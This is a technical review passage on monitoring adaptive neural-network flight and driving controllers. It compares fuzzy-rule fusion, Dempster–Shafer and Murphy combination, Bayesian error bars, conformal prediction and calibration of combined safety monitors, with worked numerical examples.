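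Later systems used stages for monitoring, though not to rate a neural network's output. The 2011 patent application *Fuzzy inference apparatus and methods, systems and apparatuses using such inference apparatus*, from the University of Leicester and BAE Systems, describes health monitoring for a group of uncrewed aircraft. In the first stage, small fuzzy systems on each aircraft assess things like airspeed and fuel. The second stage turns their results into a diagnosis of the aircraft, and the third rates the whole group on a scale from "OK" through "unstable" and "damaged" to "shutdown".

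The airspeed system takes elevator angle, aileron angle and wind as inputs, each with three fuzzy sets. Fuel level has four sets. A full table for all four inputs would have 108 rules, but separate systems for airspeed and fuel have at most 27 and 4. The inventors separated them because fuel has little effect on airspeed over short periods, and because the fuel system can run less often. These reasons justify the split better than the number of rules alone, since rules combining fuel and airspeed would have added little.

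The application also includes different membership functions for good and bad weather. In bad weather, a wind of 10 m/s may not count as large, while in good weather even a fraction of a metre per second can. Mladenovski's running maximum also adapts the meaning of words like "large" to the situation, but it uses the largest value earlier in the flight rather than the present weather. The system has to identify the weather correctly, and each set of rules needs its own checks.

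The higher stages need only the fact that an aircraft is damaged, not the cause, which the inventors present as an advantage. This keeps the rules simple, but an operator deciding whether to bring the aircraft home will still want the cause, so the lower stages' results should remain available.

Linda, Manic and McJunkin (2011), in *Anomaly Detection for Resilient Control Systems Using Fuzzy-Neural Data Fusion Engine*, reduced the number of rules further in a system for an energy plant at Idaho National Laboratory. For each part of the plant, neural networks predict what nine sensors will measure over the next minute. A full fuzzy table for the nine prediction errors would need 512 rules, even with only two sets per sensor. The researchers instead passed on the largest error and the rate at which that sensor's value was changing. Four rules then cover everything:

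| Largest error | Sensor changing slowly | Sensor changing fast |
|---|---|---|
| small | small anomaly | small anomaly |
| high | high anomaly | medium anomaly |

The rules give a high error less weight during rapid changes because the predictions are often wrong then, even when nothing is broken. In simulations, the rules reduced the alarm at the start of a normal change of operation. The anomaly level still rose when a valve stuck and when an intruder gradually opened one. The researchers plotted each case but gave no rates of missed faults or false alarms.

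Anyone can check these four rules in a minute and easily see their drawbacks. Nine sensors with large errors have no more effect than one, because only the largest error counts. A fault that changes a sensor's value quickly gets a lower rating than one that develops slowly, so a sudden failure could look less serious than a gradual one.

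## The simulated aircraft failures and the comparison with Dempster–Shafer fusion (2004–2006)

Mladenovski tested the fuzzy system on nine recordings from an F-15 flight simulator built by NASA and West Virginia University. A control surface fails in seven of the recordings, and the other two contain no failures. For comparison, he ran the same monitor readings through a second method based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. This method gives a lower and an upper bound on confidence instead of a single level.

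Each recording has 800 frames at 20 frames per second, or 40 seconds of flight, and any failure occurs at frame 600. The network learned only from frames 500 to 700, which cover five seconds of normal flight before the failure and five seconds after it. At every frame, the four monitors measured their distances, and both methods fused the scaled readings.

The failures affected either a stabilator (a movable tail surface that mainly controls pitch) or an aileron (a wing flap that controls roll). A locked surface stays at one angle whatever the controller commands. In the table, monitors 1 to 4 are the distances to the closest neuron, the second closest, the neighbours and the non-neighbours, assuming Mladenovski numbered his plots in the same order as his list.

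| Failure | Monitor readings | Dempster–Shafer bounds | Fuzzy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left stabilator locked at 0° | spikes, highest in 1 and 4 | both fell, gap widened | similar fall |
| Left stabilator locked at +3° | large spikes in all four | very large fall, 60 frames to recover | very low, 60 frames to recover |
| Left stabilator locked at −3° | 1 highest, then 4 | about 0.7, gap about 0.2 | about 0.7 |
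| Left stabilator half missing | very high in 1 and 4, large in 2 and 3 | below 0.4, gap up to 0.4 | large fall, about 60 frames to recover |
| Right aileron locked at +3° | 1 far above the others | about 0.7 and 0.9 | slight fall |
| Right aileron locked at −3° | small rise | 0.8 and 0.9, 10 frames to recover | similar |
| Right aileron half missing | 0.2 at most | small, brief fall | small, brief fall |
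| None (two recordings) | very low | high, very small gap | high |

Mladenovski interprets the worst stabilator failures to mean that nobody should trust the network's corrections for 60 frames (three seconds), while the network learns how the damaged aircraft behaves. With the aileron locked at −3°, half a second would be enough.

He doesn't explain why a jam at +3° was so much worse than one at −3° for the same stabilator. The difference probably depends on where the surface would otherwise have been, since a jam close to the angle it needs changes little.

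The mild result for the half-missing aileron is harder to accept, because another paper from the same group has evidence against it. In *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*, Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues examined the four monitors without fusing them, for the stabilator locked at +3° and for the half-missing aileron. The readings returned to near zero within about 50 frames after the stabilator failure, which roughly agrees with Mladenovski, but took longer after the aileron failure. A separate detector, which learned the boundary of normal flight data, also placed the aileron data further outside that boundary than the stabilator data.

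The two papers may have used different recordings or different parts of the flight controller's network (Liu and colleagues tested one of its five subnetworks). Another possible cause is that Mladenovski scaled each error by the largest so far, so a big error in the first five seconds would make a later one look small. Liu and colleagues describe no such scaling.

### Dempster's rule and the missing "don't know"

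Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed their theory in the 1960s and 1970s. Each source of evidence distributes a total belief of 1 over sets of possible answers. Here the possible answers are E, that the network's output is in error, and C, that it can be trusted. A source might give 0.3 to E, 0.5 to C and the remaining 0.2 to the set {E, C}, which represents belief that the evidence doesn't assign to either answer alone. In probability theory, the values for E and C would have to add up to 1.

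Dempster's rule combines two sources m₁ and m₂. For any non-empty set A,

m(A) = Σ m₁(X) m₂(Y) / (1 − K), summed over all X and Y whose overlap is exactly A

K = Σ m₁(X) m₂(Y), summed over all X and Y that have no overlap

K measures conflict as the share of the combined belief that falls on contradictory pairs, such as E from one source and C from the other. The rule discards this share and scales up the rest to add up to 1.

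Mladenovski gave each reading x to E and the whole remainder, 1 − x, to C. Nothing was left for "don't know". Under Dempster's rule, readings x₁ to x₄ would then give

confidence = Π(1 − xᵢ) / (Π xᵢ + Π(1 − xᵢ))

where Π means the product over the four monitors. Suppose one monitor reads 0.9 and the other three read 0.1. The products are 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.0729 for C and 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.0009 for E, so the confidence is 0.0729 / 0.0738, or 0.988. The alarm has all but vanished. Conflict accounted for 93% of the combined belief, and the rule threw it away.

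In this arithmetic, a reading of 0.1 counts as evidence of nine to one in the network's favour. Three such readings combined with one of nine to one against the network leave odds of 81 to 1 in its favour. These odds would be correct if the monitors were independent, their readings were calibrated probabilities and error was initially as likely as not, but the monitors are not independent and nobody had calibrated them.

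Another option was to assign the remainder, 1 − x, to "don't know". A low reading would then count as a lack of evidence against the network instead of evidence for it, and the sources would never conflict. The combined belief in E would be 1 − Π(1 − xᵢ), which is 0.93 in the example, so the alarm would still be raised. The drawback is that mild readings accumulate, so four readings of 0.3 would produce a belief of 0.76 that the output is wrong.

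Which version is better depends on whether a small distance is evidence that the network is right. A network that has learned wrong data perfectly also produces small distances, which is an argument for using "don't know".

### Murphy's rule averages log-odds

Because his monitors depended on each other, Mladenovski replaced Dempster's rule with a modified one by the roboticist Robin Murphy. Murphy (1998), in *Dempster-Shafer Theory for Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Mobile Robots*, examined how useful the theory is for combining a robot's sensors. The modified rule raises each product to a power n between 0 and 1. For two readings x and y, the combined error is

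m(x, y) = (xy)ⁿ / ((xy)ⁿ + ((1 − x)(1 − y))ⁿ)

This is Dempster's rule when n = 1, and lower values of n suit more strongly correlated sources. Mladenovski used the neutral value, 0.5, because he didn't know how correlated his monitors were.

The formula looks simpler in log-odds. The log-odds of a reading are L(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), which is 0 for a reading of 0.5, about −2.2 for 0.1 and about +2.2 for 0.9. Dividing m by 1 − m cancels the denominator and leaves

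L(m(x, y)) = n × (L(x) + L(y))

With n = 0.5, the rule takes the average of the two log-odds. Combining a reading with a copy of itself gives the same reading, which is sensible for monitors that largely repeat each other. Dempster's rule would turn two readings of 0.1 into a combined error of 0.012 because it treats the copy as new evidence.

Mladenovski combined the first two monitors, then combined the result with the third, and then with the fourth. Each step halves the weight of everything before it:

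L = L₁/8 + L₂/8 + L₃/4 + L₄/2

The last monitor counts as much as the other three together. Murphy had designed the rule for observations that arrive over time, where it can make sense for the newest to count most. The flight monitors all report at the same moment and have no natural order, and the order changes the answer a great deal:

| Place of the 0.9 among three readings of 0.1 | Its weight | Confidence |
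|---|---|---|
| first or second | 1/8 | 0.84 |
| third | 1/4 | 0.75 |
| last | 1/2 | 0.50 |

Mladenovski used this by reporting the lowest and highest confidence that any order can produce. Four monitors have only 24 orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so he looked for a shortcut. He proved by induction that sorting the readings from smallest to largest always gives the lowest confidence, and that the reverse order gives the highest. This is because the confidence in log-odds is a weighted sum, which is largest when the largest weights go to the largest values.

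### What the gap tells an operator

According to Mladenovski, the network can't be trusted while both bounds are low and the gap between them is large. With the readings sorted from smallest to largest, the gap in log-odds is

3/8 × (L₄ − L₁) + 1/8 × (L₃ − L₂)

The gap between the bounds depends only on the differences between the readings, so it measures how much the monitors disagree. If all four read 0.9, both bounds are 0.1 and the gap is zero. An operator who reacted only to a wide gap would miss this alarm, the clearest the system can give. The level of the bounds is better treated as the warning, and a wide gap as a reason to check the individual monitors.

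The gap between the bounds shows only how far the answer depends on an arbitrary order. It isn't a margin of error, because the bounds, unlike a confidence interval, aren't designed to contain the true value with a stated frequency. Bounds of 0.84 and 0.50 don't imply that the output is right between 50% and 84% of the time.

Readings of 0 and 1 are also a problem, because their log-odds are infinite. Mladenovski replaced them with numbers just inside the scale. He didn't give the numbers, but they affect the result. If one monitor reads 1 and three read 0.1, replacing the 1 with 0.99 gives bounds of 0.23 and 0.79, while replacing it with 0.999999 gives bounds of 0.003 and 0.55. His scaling produces a reading of exactly 1 whenever a monitor exceeds its previous maximum, which is most likely to happen in a serious failure. The fuzzy system doesn't have this problem, since it treats a reading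 of 1 as "bad" to the degree 1.

### One monitor alone

The two methods differed most when the right aileron locked at +3°. The first monitor's reading rose far above the other three. The lower Dempster–Shafer bound fell to about 0.7 and the upper bound to about 0.9, while the fuzzy confidence level hardly moved.

Mladenovski's 81 rules are unpublished, but the points scheme from the previous section (one point for a normal reading, two for a bad one) shows how this can happen. The table below assigns the five levels values of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, uses the product for AND, and averages the rules' outputs weighted by firing strength. Three monitor readings stay at 0.1 while the fourth gets worse.

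| Fourth reading | Fuzzy level | Murphy, lower bound | Murphy, upper bound | Dempster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.88 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.988 |

When the fourth reading rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the fuzzy level falls by 0.07 and the lower bound falls by 0.15. Under this scheme, one normal reading alongside three good ones still means very high confidence. The lower bound falls more because the worst monitor always gets half the weight.

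A designer could stop the other monitors from masking an alarm by ruling that any bad reading makes confidence low at best. In the points scheme, this would change the conclusions of 34 of the 81 rules. It would also multiply false alarms. If each monitor gave a bad reading in 1% of normal frames, independently of the others, at least one reading would be bad in 3.9% of frames, or about 0.8 times a second at this frame rate. Correlated monitors would give somewhat fewer false alarms, but the designer would still have to accept more of them to prevent masking.

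Applying the veto only to the distance to the closest neuron would change just 10 rules. That distance is apparently the monitor reading that rose in the aileron test.

The first monitor rose alone partly because of the scaling. The second closest neuron can't be nearer than the closest one, so the second distance must have been at least as large as the first before scaling. The high scaled reading means that the first distance was large compared with its own history. That is still informative, because it suggests that the network usually had a neuron near each sample and suddenly didn't.

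Mladenovski's test can't show whether the fuzzy system was right to lower its confidence only slightly, because it has no record of whether the network's corrections were still accurate. If they were, the slight fall was right and the lower bound fell too far; otherwise, the fuzzy level failed to reflect a real danger.

### How much nine recordings can show

The missing record is the most serious weakness of the 2004 evidence. Mladenovski describes the fused value as confidence in the network's response to a failure, but the monitors measure how closely the network represents its incoming data. When confidence recovers after 60 frames, the network has fitted the new data, but its corrections may still be wrong. Comparing those corrections with the reference derivatives Hageman and colleagues had calculated would have shown whether low confidence coincided with large errors.

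Mladenovski also chose the smooth membership functions and the centroid by looking at the same recordings he then used as the test. He kept none back to test how the finished design would handle a failure that hadn't influenced it, though he could easily have set aside three of the nine.

Mladenovski gives no false-alarm rate, and the recordings are too short to estimate a useful one. The frames he used contain 55 seconds without a failure, made up of ten seconds in each of the two normal recordings and five before each of the seven failures. Even if the system raised no false alarm in that time, the usual statistical rule for zero events would allow a true rate of up to about 200 an hour at the 95% level. It is also unclear what would count as an alarm, because he left the threshold to the user.

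All the failures are sudden changes to a control surface. A slow failure could be harder to detect, because a network that keeps learning might follow the drift closely enough for all four distances to stay small. The network also learns for only five seconds before each failure. In a real flight, the running maximum would have had much longer to pick up a large value.

Mladenovski wrote that his techniques "surpass the state-of-the-art methods" for verifying adaptive systems. His experiments don't support this claim, because they compare his two methods only with each other. They do show that both methods run fast enough for real use and that their output visibly responds to most sudden failures. He thought the Dempster–Shafer method gave more information and the fuzzy one was easier to turn into a simple signal for the pilot. That seems fair, and the aileron test gives some support to his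 view that the Dempster–Shafer method is more informative.

### After the thesis

*Run-time assessment of neural network control systems*, a book chapter by Cukic, Fuller and colleagues including Mladenovski (2006), presents both fusion methods. It again uses simulator data but makes much more careful claims. It offers "heuristic evidence" that monitoring and fusion can help assess risk, and treats them as a complement to traditional validation for cases where it fails. Work on the fuzzy rules, the membership functions and the traffic-light display was still under way.

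Other work by the group filled some of the gaps for the monitors, but not for the fuzzy level. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, measured the monitors' performance with ROC curves, which plot the share of real events a detector catches against its false alarm rate as the threshold changes. The 2004 thesis has no results of this kind. However, the monitors were detecting unstable learning, which Yerramalla calls a "heuristic measure of correctness". The dissertation also shows how to use the size of a disturbance to predict how many learning cycles the network needs to become stable again.

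A year later, Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues (2006) combined the monitors using Murphy's rule in *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems*. The group may have come to prefer Murphy's rule to the fuzzy rules.

Neither fusion method addresses how to tell a passing disturbance from a lasting failure. Liu, Cukic and colleagues (2006) took up this question in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, with a detector that uses both the size and the duration of an anomaly. They also found that the four distance monitors suit a network that learns from one new sample in every control cycle, but not one that learns from a stored batch of data. For batch learning, they attached a statistical measure of confidence to each of the network's outputs.

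NASA eventually let a neural network learn while it was influencing the F-15's controls. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* describes flights in 2006 in which the network changed the aircraft's handling in real time while the flight control system imitated failures. By then the project had moved to a design that adapted directly to the controller's feedback errors without first identifying the aircraft's derivatives, so monitors that measure distances to the neurons of a dynamic cell structure would have needed replacing. Mladenovski and Cukic and colleagues report results for the fuzzy fusion only on simulator data, and it most likely never flew.

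## Confidence levels with a statistical meaning (2003–2024)

Mladenovski never specified how often the network should be right when the confidence level is 0.7, so no test could have shown the level to be wrong. Other researchers, some on the same NASA project, made claims about their numbers that could be disproved by checking which outputs were right and which were wrong.

### Checking a confidence level by counting

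To check calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency, a tester collects many moments, finds out afterwards whether each output was right, groups the moments by confidence level and counts. These counts are invented, for 1,000 images from a runway detector:

| Confidence level | Images | Output right | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 558 | 0.93 | 0.02 too high |
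| 0.80 | 200 | 140 | 0.70 | 0.10 too high |
| 0.60 | 120 | 66 | 0.55 | 0.05 too high |
| 0.30 | 80 | 36 | 0.45 | 0.15 too low |

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, measure such gaps in three ways. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases:

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.05 + 0.08 × 0.15 = 0.05

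The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 0.15. The paper adds a conservative calibration error, which counts only overconfidence and is 0.10 here. It ignores underconfidence on the grounds that false alarms are safe and missed alarms are not, but false alarms are not safe in a car that brakes at every alarm.

A monitor can be well calibrated without being useful. The detector in the table is right in 800 of the 1,000 images, so a monitor that always reported 0.8 would be perfectly calibrated but would never single out an image the detector got wrong. Testers therefore also use the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the confidence level and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and the score is 0.135 for the table and 0.160 for the constant 0.8. Another common measure, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen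 right output has a higher confidence level than a randomly chosen wrong one, and it is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses.

The counts have to be large, because with 120 images, chance alone could easily produce the 0.05 gap in the table. A run of 120 consecutive video frames is even weaker evidence, because at 20 frames per second it covers six seconds of one flight, and the frames are hardly separate tests.

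### Error bars on a network that is still learning

In 2004, Gupta and Schumann's *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers* presented a tool that calculates error bars for the output of a neural network in the F-15 project. The network was part of the newer controller design and learned a correction signal from the difference between the aircraft's desired and actual behaviour. The error bars mark a band around this signal that should contain the true value with a probability of 95%.

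The method is Bayesian, so it assigns a probability to every possible set of network weights (the network's adjustable numbers) according to how well that set fits the training data, rather than treating the weights as exact. Different weights produce different outputs, and the spread of those outputs gives the width of the band.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe the network as a weighted sum of products of fixed functions of its inputs. For a network of this form the calculation is short. If φ(x) is the list of products for input x, S is the covariance matrix of the weights and s² is the variance of the noise, the variance of the output is

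σ²(x) = s² + φ(x)ᵀ S φ(x)

Gupta and Schumann assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, so the band extends 1.96σ to either side. With φ(x) = (1, x), two independent weights with variances of 0.01 and 0.04, and a noise variance of 0.01, the band is ±0.28 at x = 0 and ±1.21 at x = 3. It widens because uncertainty about the slope has more effect farther from zero.

Gupta and Schumann showed three simulated runs. In the run without a failure, the band widened a little after a pilot command and narrowed again as the network adapted. In the other two, a control surface jammed and the band became much wider. One of these jams brought the aircraft close to the limit of stability, and the network's output oscillated widely. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated the failure of a canard, a small surface in front of the wing, and found that the band also widened sharply, then narrowed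 over the pilot's next commands.

Mladenovski's fuzzy level also fell after a failure and recovered. But the band is in the units of the correction signal, so an engineer can compare its width with the error the controller can tolerate. The band can also be tested, since the true value should lie outside it about 5% of the time. A simulator could supply the true values needed to count how often this happens, but neither paper reports such a count.

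In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues suggest using the band to stop and restart the network's learning. One weakness they name is that the tool can't distinguish a local solution from the global one. Training can settle on weights that no small change would improve, even though very different weights would fit far better. The band may be narrow there because the data tightly constrain the weights, even though the fit is poor.

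Johnson, Mühlegg and Szukalski (2015), in *Consistency monitoring of Adaptive Controllers using Bayesian linear regression*, came closer to a single confidence level. Their monitor calculates the probability that the error lies within a range chosen in advance. If that range is ±1 and the error is normally distributed around zero, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.95, and a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.68. They tested the monitor in a numerical simulation of an aircraft.

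### The validity index

The older F-15 network, the dynamic cell structure that Mladenovski monitored, needed a different calculation. Liu (2005), in *Validating a neural network-based online adaptive system*, defined a validity index for each of the network's outputs, using statistics collected while the network adapts. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* recommends this index as the measure of confidence for learning from stored batches of data.

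The idea came from chemical engineering. *Using radial basis functions to approximate a function and its error bounds* (Leonard, Kramer and Ungar, 1992) presents a network that calculates a confidence interval with each prediction, to show where it fits badly or has to extrapolate. Liu likewise found that the index revealed poor fit where data were sparse or learning was inadequate.

The textbook interval for a new value shows how one number can respond to both problems. If a neuron has handled n earlier samples and its errors have a standard deviation of s, the interval is

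± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and grows when n is small. (This is the general formula, not necessarily Liu's.) At the 95% level it gives:

| Situation near the neuron | n | s | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data, good fit | 50 | 0.1 | ±0.20 |
| Sparse data, good fit | 3 | 0.1 | ±0.50 |
| Plenty of data, poor fit | 50 | 0.3 | ±0.61 |

Distances alone can miss both cases. When a sample lands exactly on an isolated neuron, its distance to the closest neuron is zero, even if that neuron has learned from only three samples. But the interval, like the distances, stays small when the network has learned wrong data well.

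### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction calculates an error margin for any trained component from labelled cases not used in training. Unlike Bayesian error bars, it does not depend on assumptions about the network or the distribution of its errors.

Suppose the component is a runway detector, and an image's error score is the number of pixels the detector's box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole runway. An engineer scores 99 labelled images, sorts the scores, and finds that the 90th lowest is 12 pixels. Growing the next image's box by 12 pixels on every side then gives it at least a 90% chance of containing the whole runway.

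The proof is a matter of ranks. If the 99 old images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the 90 lowest with a probability of 90%, and in that case it is no higher than the 90th lowest of the old scores. In general, with n labelled cases and a permitted failure rate α, the margin is the k-th lowest score, where

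k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

A stricter guarantee requires more labelled images. For a failure rate of one in a thousand, k exceeds n unless there are at least 999 images, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest error among them.

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions, so it may not hold in a particular one. If one image in nine is taken at dusk, the margin could capture the runway in 95% of daylight images and only 50% of those at dusk, and the average would still be 90%.

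Exchangeability is a strong assumption for a vehicle because successive frames from one landing resemble each other more than they resemble frames from another landing. Fog that wasn't in the labelled images breaks the assumption altogether. If errors exceed 12 pixels in a third of foggy images, the margin holds in only two-thirds of them, and the calculation doesn't reveal this. Detecting the fog requires another method, such as a monitor that compares images with the training data.

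### Combining monitors of assumptions

None of these methods settles how to merge several monitors into one number. Ruchkin and colleagues approached this from formal verification, which can prove that a system with a neural network controller is safe as long as certain assumptions hold. Their framework has three steps:

1. Prove safety under explicit assumptions, and write down which combination of them is sufficient.
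2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates the probability that it holds, and calibrate that monitor on its own data.
3. Combine the estimates with a formula that suits the logic of the combination.

The combined value is an estimate of the probability that the proof applies at that moment. It differs from the probability of safety, since a system can violate an assumption and get away with it. This can happen because the real system has safe behaviours that the verified model lacks (with a probability of at most e₁), or because the assumptions rule out safe behaviours of the model (at most e₂). If the combined monitor has an expected calibration error of at most e₃ for the assumptions, Ruchkin and colleagues prove that its error for safety is at most

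e₁ + e₂ + e₃

A stronger result can be proved for overconfidence. The system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as probable as the assumptions. A monitor that never overstates the probability of the assumptions therefore never overstates the probability of safety. A fuzzy rule base lacks this guarantee, because nobody has proved that "both readings are good" implies anything about the aircraft.

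When two assumptions must both hold, the obvious formula is the product of the two estimates. Ruchkin and colleagues bound its error under several conditions:

- each monitor has a known maximum calibration error;
- the two assumptions are independent of each other once the combined value is known;
- each monitor's output already reflects everything the combined value could reveal about its assumption;
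- knowing the combined value does not increase the variance of either monitor.

If both monitors have a maximum error of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the product's expected calibration error is at most about 0.14. Its overconfidence is at most 0.30, a bound that doesn't need the condition on variance. That bound is still 0.25 for two perfectly calibrated monitors, so a combined value of 0.5 guarantees only a probability of at least 0.25. Ruchkin and colleagues prove these bounds for two monitors and leave three or more to future work.

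They describe independence as a conservative assumption unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. That warning fits systems where either assumption is enough for safety better than systems that need both. Suppose each of two assumptions holds with probability 0.9. If safety needs both, independence gives 0.81, while a shared cause that always breaks both together gives 0.9, so the product is too cautious. If either one is enough, as with a backup sensor, independence gives 0.99, but the shared cause still gives 0.9. If that cause is fog that blocks both sensors, the system is ten times as likely to fail as calculated.

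### Two simulated vehicles

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the framework on two simulated systems. In the first, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill within 110 steps. One monitor estimated whether the starting position and sensor noise were within the verified range, and the other checked whether the last six observations fitted the verified model of the car. In half of the runs, on average, the hill was steeper than the model assumed.

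The second system was an underwater vehicle that followed a pipeline and had to stay 10 to 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. Its monitors were similar, and in a third of the runs a fin could stick and limit the vehicle's turns.

The data came from 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle. The researchers calibrated the monitors on a random half of the data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 20 times. The table gives average results for predicting safety. A negative overconfidence value means that the confidence level was, on average, below the observed frequency across the whole scale.

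| Method | Car: expected error | Car: worst overconfidence | Underwater: expected error | Underwater: worst overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Product, squared | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
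| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.328 | 0.572 | 0.140 | 0.220 |

Every combination distinguished safe from unsafe moments better than either monitor alone, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.74 to 0.78 for the car and 0.81 to 0.92 for the underwater vehicle. Only the product and logistic regression were better calibrated than both single monitors in both systems, although Ruchkin and colleagues write in their abstract that combined monitors are better calibrated than single ones. The weighted average did badly on overconfidence because it gives about 0.5 when one assumption almost certainly holds and the other almost certainly doesn't, even though the chance that both hold is near zero.

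Logistic regression had the best calibration overall, but it needs records in which both monitors ran together. The product doesn't need these records, so separate teams can develop and calibrate the monitors.

The researchers also tried penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the product's overconfidence but raised its expected calibration error from 0.107 to 0.310. For the car it barely helped, because the second monitor's estimates became more conservative on average but less conservative when they were above 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning instead of a final judge of safety. That seems right, since its confidence can be 0.18 too high in part of its range even after calibration on data from the same simulator.

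### Calibrating a fuzzy level

A fuzzy level can acquire a statistical meaning in the same way as any other monitor's output. Ruchkin and colleagues calibrated their monitors with Platt scaling, which fits a straight line to the log-odds. For a fuzzy level y with log-odds L(y), the calibrated probability is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × L(y) + b)))

An algorithm chooses a and b so that p matches the labelled outcomes as well as possible. Suppose it finds a = 3 and b = 0.5 for the two-monitor Mamdani system from the steam-engine section, whose centroid runs only from 0.25 to 0.75:

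| Readings | Fuzzy level | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The curve removes the artificial ceiling and lets an engineer use counts to justify what a threshold of 0.9 means. It also makes most of the argument over defuzzification unimportant, since the centroid and the weighted average would each get a slightly different curve.

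But the curve can't distinguish between situations to which the rules give the same level. For example, readings of 0 and 1 produce a fuzzy level of 0.5, and so do two readings of 0.5. If the component is right 40% of the time in the first situation and 80% in the second, and both are equally common, the calibrated probability is 0.6 for each, which is correct on average but too high for the first situation and too low for the second.

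This also makes the curve fragile when conditions shift. Suppose that one sensor gets dirty over the winter and readings of 0 and 1 now make up 90% of the cases at this level. The component is then right in

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44

of them, while the curve still gives 0.6. Nothing has changed in the component, the rules or the accuracy for any pair of readings. If snow also makes the component less accurate at the same readings, the error grows, and only new labelled data can reveal it.

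Conformal prediction offers a second use for the fuzzy level y. The engineer divides each image's error score by 1 − y, sorts the ratios, and picks the one at the rank that gives the desired confidence. Multiplying that ratio by 1 − y for a new image gives its margin. If the 90th lowest of 99 ratios is 20 pixels, the margin is 5 pixels at a fuzzy level of 0.75 and 15 pixels at 0.25. The 90% guarantee holds however bad the expert's rules are, if the engineer fixed them beforehand and the images are exchangeable. Bad rules just make the margins wider than necessary.

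When labelled data is available, logistic regression may make the fuzzy rules unnecessary, since it can work directly on the monitor readings. It was the best-calibrated method in the experiments of Ruchkin and colleagues. The fuzzy rules are easier to read, and they can express combinations that a single weighted sum can't, such as a bad reading that matters only when another is also bad. Whether these advantages justify keeping the rules depends on the monitors, and comparing the two methods on the same data could settle the question.

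### When there are hardly any failures to count

The best argument for hand-written rules is that data are scarce in the cases that matter most. Suppose the component was wrong in 3 of 10,000 independent moments with good readings. The 95% interval for its failure rate is then about 0.6 to 8.8 per 10,000. If both monitors gave bad readings only four times, and the output was right in three of them, the observed frequency of correct output is 0.75, but the 95% interval is 0.19 to 0.99. An expert who writes "if both readings are bad, confidence is low" may well know more than those four cases can show.

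The underwater vehicle is a less extreme example. Over 20 random splits of its 194 runs, the product's worst overconfidence averaged 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. For the car, which had ten times as many runs, the standard deviation was only 0.01. A designer with a few hundred recorded drives or flights may not know how overconfident a calibrated monitor is at its worst.

Scarce data don't make the expert's rule correct, however, and the designer can combine the two sources openly. Suppose the expert thinks that the output is right 20% of the time when both readings are bad, and the designer gives this opinion the weight of ten imaginary cases, two of them right. With three right outputs in four real cases, the estimate is

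(2 + 3) / (10 + 4) = 0.36

After 300 right outputs in 400 cases, the estimate would be 302 / 410, or 0.74, and the expert's opinion would hardly affect it. Giving that opinion a weight of ten is a judgement, but it is written down, so others can dispute it. A fuzzy rule for the same situation has no such weight, so it stays the same until someone rewrites it.

The defence of expert-assigned levels fails for common combinations of readings. If both monitors give good readings in thousands of labelled moments, the observed frequency is easy to count and is a better basis for the confidence level than an expert's "high".

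## Fuzzy rules learned from driving data (2025–2026)

It is fairly easy to record when a car's object detector is right or wrong, because people have already labeled the vehicles and pedestrians in large sets of driving images. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used such images to learn fuzzy rules that predict when a detector will miss something. The rules use only operating conditions, such as weather, time of day and brightness, so the monitor works with any detector and can keep learning after engineers retrain the detector.

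Members of the same group had already applied fuzzy sets to the operational design domain, which usually has sharp boundaries. In *Fuzzy Interpretation of Operational Design Domains in Autonomous Driving*, Salvi, Weiss and colleagues (2022) divided the domain into fragments so that a car could adapt its driving smoothly as conditions changed. For example, if the following distance is 30 metres in light rain and 50 metres in heavy rain, and the current rain is "light" to the degree 0.7 and "heavy" to the degree 0.3, the weighted average is 36 metres. In simulations of one car following another through changing weather, the method adapted without endangering safety.

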